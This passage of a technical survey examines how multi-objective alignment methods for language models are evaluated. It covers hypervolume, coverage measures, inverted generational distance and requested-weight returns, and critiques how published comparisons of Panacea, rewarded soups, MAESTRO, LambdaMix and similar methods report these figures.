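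The unequal grids make some of these comparisons less reliable than others. ParetoHqD's value is about twice that of MORLHF, which is more than the extra points would plausibly explain. RiC leads MODPO by only 25%, and the grid alone could account for much of that, as the straight-front example shows. The unequal grids can't explain MORLHF's narrow lead over rewarded soups, since more points could only have raised MORLHF's value. Scoring every method on the same five vectors would remove the problem without any further training.

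Hypervolume reflects only what the scorers measure. In the same table, Gu and colleagues also count collapsed answers, which they define as those that repeat a short phrase more than three times or contain fewer than five words. RiC has the second-highest hypervolume, yet 42% of its answers are collapsed.

A conditioned model can use a large grid with less compute than a separately trained family, because it needs no extra training. Pooling the points from several training runs before computing the hypervolume raises the result, as a larger grid does. It is safer to compute one value per run and report the mean and spread, as Lee and colleagues do over five seeds.

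Evaluators also have to decide whether to count random mixtures of settings. If they do, hypervolume is the area under the straight lines between points instead of the area under the staircase. With the reference point at (0, 0), this raises C from 17 to 18.5 and S from 12.5 to 18, so C's lead shrinks from 4.5 to 0.5. S then scores higher than C once the reference point is more than 0.2 below zero on each objective, compared with 1.8 without mixtures.

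The number of objectives affects hypervolume more than anything else, because each objective multiplies the volume by another side length. A box with sides of 0.8 has a volume of 0.51 in three dimensions and 0.11 in ten. Zhong and colleagues report a similar fall for Panacea, from 0.50 with three chat objectives to 0.12 with ten, and a fall from 0.29 to 0.01 for rewarded soups. They conclude that Panacea is an order of magnitude better on the ten-objective problem.

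Taking the m-th root of a hypervolume over m objectives gives the side of a cube with the same volume, which is easier to compare:

| Objectives | Panacea, hypervolume | Soup, hypervolume | Panacea, side of cube | Soup, side of cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Measured this way, Panacea's side is 1.2 to 1.33 times as long as the soup's, and the advantage is about the same at ten objectives as at four. The soup's hypervolume at ten objectives is rough, because 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which gives a side between 0.59 and 0.66. The comparison also assumes that the reference point is equally far away on every objective. Even so, most of the apparent tenfold lead comes from raising a modest advantage to the tenth power.

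### Why figures from different set-ups do not compare

Panacea's hypervolume lead over rewarded soups varies widely across the paper's two-objective experiments. Zhong and colleagues train both methods for helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 1 model. With reinforcement learning and hypervolume measured on reward scores, Panacea gets 915 and the soup 517, a lead of 77%. With direct preference optimisation and hypervolume measured on preference accuracy, Panacea gets 0.322 and the soup 0.319, a lead of less than 1%. With the weighted Tchebycheff rule in place of the weighted sum, Panacea gets 0.317, slightly less than the soup.

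The first two numbers, 915 and 517, are large mainly because of their units. Zhong and colleagues multiply the outputs of their reward models by 5 to match the scale of a publicly released one. If the reference point is scaled by the same factor, this makes every area 25 times larger, and without it the two numbers would be about 37 and 21. With conciseness as a third objective and a different starting model, Panacea's hypervolume is 17,097. This is not evidence of a better front, because a volume over three objectives can't be compared with an area over two.

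The 77% and 1% leads have no units, but they still can't be compared. The two experiments differ in the training algorithm and in what the axes measure, and a percentage lead also depends on the reference point. Each result supports a claim about the two methods within its own set-up, but neither shows how large Panacea's advantage is in general.

### Training models to maximise hypervolume

If hypervolume measures both the quality and the spread of a set of models, a developer can train for it directly. HaM, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, does this for users whose priorities are unknown in advance. It trains several policies together, without a weight vector, so that they offer different trade-offs.

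To save memory, the policies share one network and differ only in the final layer, or head, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The experiments mostly use five heads. For each head and objective, HaM computes a weighted log-likelihood L, which is high when the head gives high probability to the training answers that score well on that objective. L is never above zero, so HaM rescales it to between 0 and 1 as max((L + z) / z, 0), where z is a positive setting.

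Training then raises the hypervolume of the heads, measured from zero. With two heads and two objectives, the formula is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) × min(b₁, b₂), where aₖ and bₖ are the rescaled values for head k. The first two terms are the areas of the heads' rectangles, and the last subtracts their overlap. Two identical heads at (0.7, 0.7) give 0.49. Heads at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.60, although all these heads have a weighted sum of 0.7 at equal weights. The objective therefore pushes the heads apart, which training each head on a weighted sum would not guarantee.

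Mukherjee and colleagues treat z as a tunable parameter, which in effect sets the reference point, because a head whose weighted log-likelihood is −z sits at zero. A large z puts the reference point far away, and by the argument for C and S this favours heads that are extreme on one objective. The choice of reference point in HaM therefore affects what the models learn as well as how they score.

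For more heads, the formula adds and subtracts the overlaps of every group of heads. Five heads have 31 such groups and eight have 255, so the computation roughly doubles with each added head. The random-ray estimate would avoid this growth, but the researchers had so few heads that they did not need it.

They also show that hypervolume has diminishing returns, meaning that a new point adds less to a large set than to a smaller one inside it. From this they argue that step-by-step optimisers should work well. The argument is only suggestive, because the standard guarantee for such functions applies to picking items one at a time from a fixed list, while HaM adjusts the parameters of all the heads at once.

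The tests used language models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and compared HaM with RiC and with models trained separately on weighted sums. HaM's front dominated both alternatives in six of the twelve plots and at least one of them in ten. The researchers grouped 200 prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each combination of policy and cluster, rather than averaging over a whole test set. A cluster of innocuous prompts can score well on harmlessness under any policy, so part of the spread comes from the prompts. In one test, eight heads gave a better front than four, perhaps partly because there were more points to choose from.

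### Reporting hypervolume so that others can use it

Publishing the evaluated points is the most useful remedy and the easiest. With a table of eleven pairs of averages per method, anyone can recompute the hypervolume from a different reference point, add a new method or check for dominance directly.

The evaluator should fix the reference point before the comparison, independently of the methods being compared. A natural choice is the lowest average score the developer would accept on each objective. Hypervolume then measures how much a method offers above that floor, and a point below the floor adds nothing, since the developer would not deploy it. If no such floor exists, the evaluator can use the scores of a fixed set of poor answers, with a margin. The paper should report the reference point next to the results, along with any factor applied to the reward scores.

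Normalising the scores makes objectives easier to compare, because a margin of 0.1 then means the same thing on each axis. The normalising constants need to be chosen as carefully as the reference point. If the evaluator maps the worst and best scores in the current comparison to 0 and 1, adding a method can change the constants and therefore every hypervolume. Taking the constants from a fixed set of answers avoids this. Linear rescaling preserves the ratios between methods' hypervolumes, as long as the reference point is rescaled in the same way.

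Reporting hypervolume at several reference points shows whether a ranking is robust to the choice of reference. With two objectives, the evaluator can also find the reference point where the ranking changes, which for C and S is 1.8 below zero on each axis. A reader can then judge whether a reference that far away is reasonable.

Set A weakly dominates set B exactly when A's hypervolume is at least as high as B's from every possible reference point. If A did not weakly dominate B, B would have a point that A does not cover, and a reference point just below it would give B a positive hypervolume and A zero. For C and S, a reference point at (5, −1) gives S an area of 1 and C zero, while one at (2.5, 3.5) gives C 0.25 and S zero. Together these two comparisons prove that the sets are incomparable, which a comparison from a single reference point cannot do.

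## Coverage: how much of the range is reached

Hypervolume combines how good a method's trade-offs are with how widely they spread. Researchers use "coverage" to describe the spread alone, but the word can mean three different properties: how far the ends of the front extend, how evenly the points lie between the ends, and how close every part of a reference front is to the method's nearest point. A method can do well on one of these without doing well on the others. All three differ from the two-set coverage described earlier.

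### Span

The span of an empirical front is the difference between its best and worst scores on each objective. C's scores run from 1 to 4.5 on the first objective and from 1 to 5 on the second, so its span is 3.5 by 4. S's span is 6 by 6.

Soups get part of this advantage automatically because the two ends of S are the single-objective models. A conditioned model has to approximate both with one set of parameters. C covers 58% of the range between the single-objective models on the first objective and 67% on the second.

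Span also helps show how much training adds to prompting. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and tested it on another pair, changing only the text that states the weights. The trained model traced most of a front, and its range was four to five times as wide as the starting model's under the same prompts.

A wider span is not always better. If S's end at (0, 6) moved to (−3, 6), the span on the first objective would grow from 6 to 9, although the model had only become worse. Reporting the best score on each objective alongside the span would show that the best scores had not improved. Span also depends only on the extremes, so S would still span 6 by 6 if it lost its three middle points.

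### Sparsity and spacing

Sparsity is the usual measure of the gaps between points. The evaluator puts the N points in order along the front and averages the squared distance between neighbours:

sparsity = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁‖²

A lower average is supposed to be better. C's four squared gaps are 1.25, 1.25, 2 and 4.25, which average 2.19. S's are 6.25, 3.25, 2 and 8, which average 4.88.

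Papers define sparsity differently. Zhong and colleagues also divide by the number of objectives, which halves both figures. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the distances without squaring them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a definition from 2020 that sorts the scores on each objective separately and adds up the squared gaps. With two objectives and no dominated points, this matches the formula above, but with three it can differ. For the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), separate sorting gives 1.5 and the formula above gives 2.

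Spacing measures how much the gaps between neighbouring points vary. The appendix by Zhong and colleagues defines it as the standard deviation √((1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²), where dᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour and d̄ is the mean of these distances. Lower is again supposed to be better.

| Measure | C | S |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 3.5 by 4 | 6 by 6 |
| Sparsity, average squared gap | 2.19 | 4.88 |
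| Sparsity, also divided by the number of objectives | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| Sparsity, average gap without the square | 1.43 | 2.14 |
| Spacing | 0.37 | 0.58 |

C has the better figure in every row except span. Its sparsity is lower than S's mostly because its front is shorter, although Zhong and colleagues interpret low sparsity as a sign that the points are evenly distributed. Sparsity is the average squared gap, which equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. The variance contributes only 0.15 of C's 2.19 and 0.31 of S's 4.88. The standard deviation is 27% of the average gap for C and 26% for S, so the two sets are about equally uneven.

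Sparsity also depends on the number of points. On a straight front of length L with N evenly spaced points, sparsity is L² / (N − 1)², so going from five points to eleven divides it by 6.25 with no change in the models. The same change raised hypervolume by only 20% in the earlier example. The *Controllability* paper warns about this effect and about sparsity's sensitivity to differences in scale between objectives. Multiplying every score by 5 makes sparsity 25 times larger.

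### Cases where these measures mislead

Suppose a model ignores the weights and always scores (3, 4). Its five points coincide, so its sparsity and spacing are both zero, the best possible values. If the evaluator removes the duplicates first, N − 1 is zero and sparsity is undefined. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from preference feedback, reports undefined sparsity in three of four environments for a baseline that converged to a single policy. It advises reading sparsity together with hypervolume, because a collapsed front can otherwise look good.

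Hypervolume doesn't always reveal the collapse, though. With a reference point of (1, 1), the model stuck at (3, 4) has a hypervolume of 6, against 5.5 for S. It therefore beats S on both measures while offering users no choice. Its span of 0 by 0 does show the collapse.

Spacing can also mislead by missing large gaps, because it uses only the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. The points (0, 6), (0.1, 5.9), (5.9, 0.1) and (6, 0) form two close pairs with a wide gap between them. Spacing is zero because every point is equally far from its nearest neighbour, while sparsity is about 22 because it includes the gap.

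Both problems appear in the results that Zhong and colleagues report for Panacea. These are their figures for reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Starting model | Measure | Rewarded soup | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Hypervolume | 517 | 915 |
| Llama 1 | Sparsity | 7,393 | 2,759 |
| Llama 1 | Spacing | 330 | 207 |
| Llama 2 | Hypervolume | 519 | 840 |
| Llama 2 | Sparsity | 890 | 5,333 |
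| Llama 2 | Spacing | 90 | 276 |

With Llama 2, the soup has much better sparsity and spacing than Panacea but much worse hypervolume. A short front would produce this pattern. If both methods had the same number of evenly spaced points, a sixfold difference in sparsity would mean that Panacea's front was about 2.4 times as long as the soup's. The plotted points would show whether the soup's front is shorter.

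When Zhong and colleagues added conciseness as a third objective, their plot showed Panacea's points evenly spread and most of the soup's points crowded into a corner. Sparsity captured this difference, at 48 for Panacea and 212 for the soup, but spacing was almost the same, at 65.8 for Panacea and a slightly better 65.2 for the soup.

The absolute sizes of these figures are hard to interpret because they don't match the printed formulas. In the two-objective experiments that measure accuracy, both scores lie between 0 and 1, so no two points can be more than 1.41 apart and spacing cannot exceed 0.71. The reported values run from 2.5 to 3.7, so they must include a scaling factor that the formulas omit. Two methods can still be compared within one experiment if the same factor applies to both.

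### Uneven points from even weights

A conditioned model's points can be unevenly spaced even if its training was perfect. Suppose the attainable front is a quarter circle, and the model reaches the best weighted sum at each of the usual eleven evenly spaced weight vectors. The points are then 6.3 degrees apart at the ends of the arc and 11.3 degrees apart in the middle. Lee and colleagues cite an older result from engineering optimisation that evenly spread weights can give very unevenly spread points.

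The evaluator can usually fill such a gap in a conditioned model or a soup by testing more weight vectors inside it, without extra training. The gap is a real limitation if the answers jump from one side to the other no matter how finely the evaluator varies the weights. In a separately trained family, each new point requires another training run.

### Distance from a reference front

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how well a set of points covers another front. For each point q on a reference front Q, the evaluator finds the nearest point in the method's set P, then averages these distances:

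IGD(P, Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ over q in Q of [ min over p in P of ‖q − p‖ ]

A lower distance is better. A set of points bunched in one region is far from the rest of the reference front, so its distance is high. *HEMO* (2026), a study of combinatorial optimisation, explains that a low distance therefore requires points that are both good and spread out.

The ideal reference would be the true front, which is unknown. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and instead use a family of separately trained models as an empirical upper bound. But Panacea outperformed that family in their Llama 1 experiment, so the family was not an upper bound.

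A common substitute is to pool the points of all the methods in the comparison and keep those that no other point dominates. *HEMO* does this, as does *Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model* (2024), which pools all the heuristics its methods generated. For C and S, the pool leaves seven points, which are all five of C's points and the two ends of S. Each method is at distance zero from the points it supplied. C's only nonzero distances are to (0, 6) and (6, 0), and its IGD is 0.46. S has nonzero distances to the five points from C, and its IGD is 0.71.

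This reference front changes with the evaluation grid. Suppose S's developers also test four weight vectors near the ends and obtain (0.2, 5.8), (0.5, 5.5), (5.5, 0.5) and (5.8, 0.2). C dominates none of these, so all four join the front, bringing it to eleven points. S's IGD falls to 0.41 and C's rises to 0.70. This reverses the ranking, although neither model has changed and S's new points lie close to ones it already had.

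A pooled reference front can also hide a collapse. Suppose the model stuck at (3, 4) is compared only with a method whose points are (1.5, 4), (2.5, 3.5) and (3, 3). The point (3, 4) dominates all three, so it becomes the entire reference front, and the collapsed model gets a perfect IGD of zero.

*MAP* (2024) uses a different substitute. It merges several models into one and searches for the merging proportions that give the best trade-offs. With two or three tasks, it treats the result of a brute-force search over a grid of proportions as the ground truth. This is a reasonable reference for judging a faster search over the same merges, but a method that trains new models could achieve better trade-offs.

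IGD penalises a method even where it beats the reference. If S's five points served as the reference, C's IGD would be 1.18, and nearly half of that would come from S's three middle points, all of which C dominates. Counting only the objectives on which a method falls short of the reference fixes this and lowers C's value to 0.5, all of it from S's two end points.

The fairest reference comes from models outside the comparison, such as a separately trained family. The evaluator should choose the reference before seeing the results and rescale the objectives to comparable units, because the distances combine both objectives.

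### When a short front is not the model's fault

If the same answers score best on both objectives, there is no trade-off, and a good conditioned model should give nearly the same answer at every weight vector. So an evaluator needs to know how much the objectives conflict before treating a short front as a failure.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the objectives conflict on answers from their starting model, before training it on any objective. They counted how often the two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way. Unrelated scores would agree on 50% of pairs, and lower values mean the objectives conflict. The paper also reports the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares their rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

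| Dataset | Objectives | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails (assistant) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails (assistant) | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF (assistant) | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
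| TL;DR (summaries) | Alternative quality score and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

For harmlessness and helpfulness, the reward models disagree on about three pairs in four, so improving one usually harms the other. For summaries, the rankings are nearly unrelated. In the last row, Lee and colleagues replaced the summary reward model with one from the OpenAssistant project. When they trained on that pair, MAESTRO collapsed to a single point and gave almost identical answers at every weight vector. The separately trained models spread out only slightly.

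They attribute the collapse to the lack of conflict in the scores. But a simplified calculation shows that agreement near 50% doesn't by itself mean the front must be short. If training reaches the optimum of the weighted sum minus the β penalty, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(weighted score / β) and rescales. Suppose the starting model's scores on the two objectives are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation ρ. The average scores then rise by (w₁ + ρw₂) / β and (ρw₁ + w₂) / β, so the front spans (1 − ρ) / β on each objective.

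With the Spearman correlations as ρ, the span is 1.66/β for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and about 30% smaller, 1.19/β, for the summary pair that collapsed. In this calculation the front shrinks to a point only when ρ is 1, meaning the two scorers always agree.

Something else must therefore have contributed. The calculation assumes that scores can always rise further, but a short, accurate summary may already score near the maximum on both objectives, which would leave no trade-off between them. The separately trained models are the best evidence that little trade-off was available, because each was trained for only one weight vector. Their scores spread only slightly, but still more than MAESTRO's, so the conditioned model itself may have caused a small part of the collapse. Comparing the two spreads is a more direct test than the agreement rate, but it requires training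 separate models for at least the two extreme weight vectors.

### How the training weights change coverage

A conditioned model also learns from the weight vectors used in training, and the developer chooses how often each kind appears. A common choice is to draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over weight vectors. With two objectives and equal parameters (α, α), it is uniform when α is 1, favours balanced weights when α is above 1, and favours extreme weights when α is below 1. The share of training requests with more than 90% of the weight on one objective is about 41% at α = 0.5, 20% at α = 1 and 0.2% at α = 5.

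Lee and colleagues compared these three sampling rules in the experiment described earlier. With α = 5, which almost never gave the model an extreme request, the front for humour and helpfulness collapsed, but the front for harmlessness and helpfulness was the best of the three. Lee and colleagues also report that the best α in the original MO-ODPO experiments was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Zhong and colleagues give extra probability to the corners, where all the weight is on one objective, so that each objective's parameters learn to serve it.

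Training on a fixed distribution of requests can leave gaps because it maximises an average score. Suppose 10% of the requests fall in a region that is hard to serve. A change that gains 1 point on the other 90% and loses 1 point on the hard region raises the average by 0.8, so training pushes the model towards it. Answers in the hard region then get worse, and the front contracts there.

MAESTRO starts with a uniform distribution of weight vectors and changes it during training. At each step, it samples eight weight vectors, scores the model's answers, and shifts the Dirichlet parameters towards the vectors with the lowest weighted scores. It first converts each score to a value between 0 and 1 based on how it compares with the others in the batch, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate. The model then trains on weight vectors from the updated distribution.

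On harmlessness and helpfulness, this covered the same span as α = 5 and gave a better trade-off at every point along it. On humour and helpfulness, it reached a region that none of the fixed settings covered. The comparison included only three fixed settings, and a finer search might have found a fixed distribution that did better.

The wording of the request also affects coverage. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of each objective and left only the percentages, the front did not extend as far at the extremes.

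Some methods can train a model to respond to the weights only if the starting model gives varied answers. MO-ODPO samples two answers, labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and trains on that label. If one answer is better on both objectives, every weight vector gives the same label, so the model can't learn from that pair how to respond to the weights. The label can change with the weights for about 74% of pairs on harmlessness and helpfulness, and for about 56% on summary quality and faithfulness.

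When Lee and colleagues reproduced MO-ODPO, the fronts stayed collapsed even for harmlessness and helpfulness, and more training moved them outwards without widening them. The original developers reported a wide front, but they used a larger model and trained all its parameters, so Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own set-up rather than to the method.

Bone Soups can collapse for a related reason. Lee and colleagues found that its front shrank at some values of β, the share of each model's own objective in its training reward, and especially at 0.6, the value its developers recommend. At 0.6, one model trains on a 60–40 mix of the two objectives and the other on a 40–60 mix, so the models may barely differ, and averaging them would then give a narrow range.

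The choice of training examples can affect coverage just as the choice of training weights can. Gu and colleagues found that the HH-RLHF dataset has many answers with middling scores and few with high or low ones. They selected small training sets for each weight vector, using either the examples with the highest weighted sum of scores or those closest to a line drawn from the ideal scores in the direction the weights imply. Selection by weighted sum often picked the same examples for different weight vectors, so the models were alike and the front was narrower. On a subset built to have an inward dent, it picked no examples from the dent, and the models left that part of the front empty.

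Gu and colleagues go further and attribute the limited coverage of all five rival methods to the weighted sum. Their experiment supports this only when the weighted sum is used to select training examples. It does not test reinforcement learning on a weighted sum, where the model generates its own answers and can reach the whole front under the conditions described earlier. The smaller weight grids for MORLHF and MODPO would also have made their fronts look sparser even if the models were equally good.

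## Whether the model delivers the trade-off that was requested

Like hypervolume, the coverage measures do not depend on which weight vector produced which point. If a bug swapped the two weights in every request to conditioned model C, so that a request for (0.25, 0.75) returned the answers meant for (0.75, 0.25), none of these measures would change.

Hypervolume can also be high in real experiments when steering is weak. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) trains a conditioned model called LambdaMix. It has one adapter (a small set of added parameters) per objective, and the weight vector sets both the mixture of adapters and the weights on the rewards. The paper also trains a control with both fixed at equal weights, then tests it at eleven different mixtures. The control's average helpfulness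 varied by only 0.12 across these mixtures, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. Its hypervolume was still 0.820, higher than the 0.776 of the best rival method in the main comparison.

### The requested-weight return

The requested-weight return is the weighted sum of a model's average scores, at the weights the user asked for:

R(w) = w₁J₁(w) + w₂J₂(w) + …

Here Jᵢ(w) is the model's average score on objective i when it receives weight vector w. Papers usually report the mean of R(w) over the grid. Lee and colleagues call this mean the inner product, and Karouzos and Aletras call it alignment.

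| Weight on first objective | C | C with requests reversed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3.875 | 3.25 | 3.375 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.625 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean | 4.125 | 2.275 | 4.375 |

Reversing the requests cuts C's mean from 4.125 to 2.275, so this measure detects the bug. The measure also ranks soup S above C, because S scores very well at the two ends of the grid.

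That lead depends on how common each kind of user is. Averaging over an even grid of five vectors amounts to assuming that 40% of users care about only one objective. C does better at all three mixed weightings, and it would have the higher mean if fewer than 25% of users cared about only one objective.

The mean return also combines the quality of the answers with how well they follow the weights. If the evaluator assigned the model's points to the weight vectors at random, the expected return would be the average of all the scores, which is 3.2 for C and 2.95 for S. The rest of the mean return comes from steering and equals the sum over objectives of the covariance between weight and score. This part is 0.925 for C, 1.425 for S, and −0.925 for C with the requests reversed. C therefore gives better answers on average, while S responds more strongly to the weights.

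In practice the steering part can be very small. On helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 9-billion-parameter starting model, LambdaMix has a mean return of 0.910 after Karouzos and Aletras rescale the scores. Given how much its scores change across the grid, steering can account for at most 0.03 of that 0.910.

A model that can't be steered may even have a higher mean return than one that can. In the same experiment, the dynamic-weighting method of Lu and colleagues produced a single fixed model with a hypervolume of 0.732. For one point measured from zero, hypervolume is the product of the two scores, so their average, which is also the fixed model's mean return, must be at least √0.732, or 0.856. Three conditioned models have lower mean returns: Panacea at 0.830, MOC at 0.842, and PRISM, which combines the predictions of several jointly trained branches, at 0.836. All three are re-implementations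 by Karouzos and Aletras, so the originals might do better.

### The worst-served weight

The mean return can be high even if the model does badly on one weight vector. The worst-case return is the lowest R(w) on the grid, and the preference gap is the highest R(w) minus the lowest. C has a worst case of 3.5 and a gap of 1.5, against 3 and 3 for S, so C is better on both. Adding weight vectors to the grid can only lower the worst case and widen the gap, but it can only raise hypervolume.

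Lee and colleagues report both measures as averages over five training runs with different seeds:

| Method | Harmless–helpful, worst case | Harmless–helpful, gap | Humour–helpful, worst case | Humour–helpful, gap | Summary–faithful, worst case | Summary–faithful, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.293 | 2.032 | 0.349 | 2.001 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 2.003 | 0.665 | 1.820 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
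| RiC | 0.024 | 2.162 | −0.049 | 2.313 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 1.245 | 0.196 | 1.347 | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.084 | 1.110 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

MAESTRO has the best worst case and the smallest gap on both assistant pairs, which use the BeaverTails prompts. Its lead on the worst case is much larger than the variation between seeds. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the standard deviation of the worst case is 0.029 for MAESTRO and 0.018 for Bone Soups, the runner-up.

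Adding the gap to the worst-case return gives the return at the best-served weight vector. For harmlessness and helpfulness, this is 1.92 for MAESTRO, 2.33 for the rewarded soup and 2.41 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO's gap is 0.87 smaller than the rewarded soup's, but only 0.47 of that comes from a better worst case, and the other 0.40 comes from a lower return at its best-served weight vector.

On summaries, Panacea has the highest mean return of the five methods, 0.670, but by far the lowest worst case.

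Lee and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the weights can also have a small gap, so they advise reading the gap together with the worst case and the front itself. The worst case doesn't help much, though. Suppose a model ignores the weights and answers every request by choosing at random between C's settings for (3, 4) and (4, 3). Its average scores are (3.5, 3.5), so its return is 3.5 at every weight vector. It matches C's worst case and has a gap of zero, but gives users no control.

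This follows from a general result, the minimax theorem. If the set of attainable models is closed under mixing, then

min over w of [ max over p of w·p ] = max over p of [ min over i of pᵢ ],

where p runs over the attainable points. The left side is the best worst case that any conditioned model can achieve. The right side is the best worst case of a single model that ignores the weights, since its least satisfied user is one who cares only about its lower-scoring objective. The two are equal, so steering cannot raise the best possible worst case. The mean return does show the difference, at 3.5 for the fixed mixture and 4.125 for C.

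### What users could have had

Expected utility is the mean return users would get if each of them could look through all of a method's points and take the one with the highest weighted sum:

EU = (1/|W|) × Σ over w in W of [ max over p in P of w·p ]

Expected utility is the highest weighted return among the method's set of points P, averaged over the grid of weight vectors W. It is 4.15 for C and 4.8 for S. Subtracting the mean requested-weight return gives the loss from imperfect steering, which is only 0.025 for C, but 0.425 for S and 1.875 for C with the requests reversed.

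S loses most at weights of 0.25 and 0.75. A user who asks for (0.25, 0.75) gets (1.5, 4), which is worth 3.375 to them, while S's end point (0, 6) would be worth 4.5. The developer could avoid this loss without any training by sending S the vector (0, 1) whenever a user asks for (0.25, 0.75). Selection bias applies here too, so the developer should test the substitutions on fresh prompts.

All of this assumes that a user's weights describe a weighted sum. But someone who asks for 25% of one quality and 75% of another may want a compromise, and would be unhappy with a model that scored 0 on the first.

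He and colleagues take the second view. They illustrate MOC with a simple game in which an agent spends its time fishing or collecting wood, and the best attainable totals of fish and wood add up to 100. MOC learns to divide its time roughly in proportion to the weights, while agents trained on the weighted sum mostly do one task or the other, which He and colleagues describe as a failure to follow the preferences. But with weights of 0.7 on wood and 0.3 on fish, 70 wood and 30 fish have a weighted sum of 58, while 100 wood and no fish have 70. The requested-weight return would rank the agent that only collects wood above the one that follows the proportions, so a developer has to decide what the weights mean before choosing a measure.

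### Why the units matter

Unlike dominance, the requested-weight return depends on the units of the scores. It adds scores from different objectives, so changing the scale of one reward changes its influence on the total.

If we divide every first-objective score by 4, the worst case becomes 1.125 for C and 1.25 for S, so S now wins. The ranking by mean is more stable in this example, because C would overtake S only if we divided the first-objective scores by more than 11.

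Adding a constant can also reverse which method has the better worst case. Subtracting 5 from every first-objective score gives a worst case of −0.5 for C and −0.25 for S. The shift lowers each request's score in proportion to its weight on that objective, so it changes which request is worst served. The difference between the two methods' means doesn't change, because both means fall by the same amount.

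This is a serious problem for reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. An evaluator could set the zero at the starting model's average on each objective and the unit at the standard deviation of its scores. A return of 1 would then mean the same thing for every method. Karouzos and Aletras apply the same formula, (s + 9) / 18, to helpfulness and harmlessness. This puts most scores between 0 and 1 but keeps any differences in zero point and scale between the two reward models.

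### Whether the scores move the right way

Raising the weight on helpfulness should make the answers more helpful. The simplest test of this is to count reversals. Karouzos and Aletras count a reversal whenever an objective's weight rises from one weight vector to the next but its average score falls. Eleven vectors give ten steps, so each objective can have up to ten reversals. A model whose scores only fluctuated at random would have about five.

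These are their results for helpfulness and harmlessness with the same 9-billion-parameter starting model:

| Method | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals, helpfulness | Reversals, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3 | 2 |
| Panacea | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5 | 5 |
| MOC | 0.19 | 0.15 | 6 | 4 |
| PRISM | 0.09 | 0.08 | 7 | 5 |

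The last three rows look like noise around a fixed point. For MOC, this contradicts the results of He and colleagues, who measure order with Kendall's tau. They rank the evaluated points by the angle of the line from a fixed reference point to each one, and compare this ranking with the ranking of the requested weights. Tau is (N_c − N_d) / (n(n − 1)/2), where N_c is the number of pairs in the right order, N_d the number in the wrong order, and n the number of points. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal.

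He and colleagues report a tau of 1.00 on both humour–helpful and harmless–helpful for MOC and for the separately trained family. The rewarded soup gets 1.00 and 0.96, and RiC gets 0.78 and 0.91. These figures don't support their conclusion that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines, because MOC ties with the separately trained family and the soup's 0.96 means that only one pair out of 55 was in the wrong order. The small p-values beside these figures mostly reflect the number of points. A perfect order has a p-value of 2/5!, or 0.017, with five points, and 2/11!, or 0.00000005, with eleven.

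The two studies of MOC differ in the starting model, the scorers and the training algorithm. Karouzos and Aletras removed the part of MOC that estimates how good an answer will be and instead compared eight answers to the same prompt. Their result may therefore reflect a weak re-implementation, or MOC may work only in some set-ups.

Tau depends only on the order of the points. C and S both get a tau of 1, and so would a model whose scores moved a thousandth of a point in the right direction at each step. A tau of 1 should therefore be reported with the span.

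### Plateaus and jumps

A model whose scores follow the order of the weights can still be hard to control, because equal changes in the weights can change the scores by very unequal amounts. When the weight on C's first objective goes from 0.75 to 1, the second score falls by 2, half its range, while the first rises by only 0.5. An evaluator can report the largest change in a score between neighbouring weights as a share of that score's range, which is 50% for C's second objective and 33% for S's.

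Counting reversals does not detect plateaus, where different weight vectors give the same scores. In another experiment by Karouzos and Aletras, models rewrite online comments to hide personal details such as age, while keeping as much of the wording as possible. With a 27-billion-parameter starting model, one version of LambdaMix had no reversals, but five of its eleven weight vectors gave the same pair of scores. A version without reward normalisation gave eleven different pairs, with three reversals on the privacy score. The test set has only 111 comments and each gets a yes-or-no privacy verdict, so a single changed verdict can cause a reversal.

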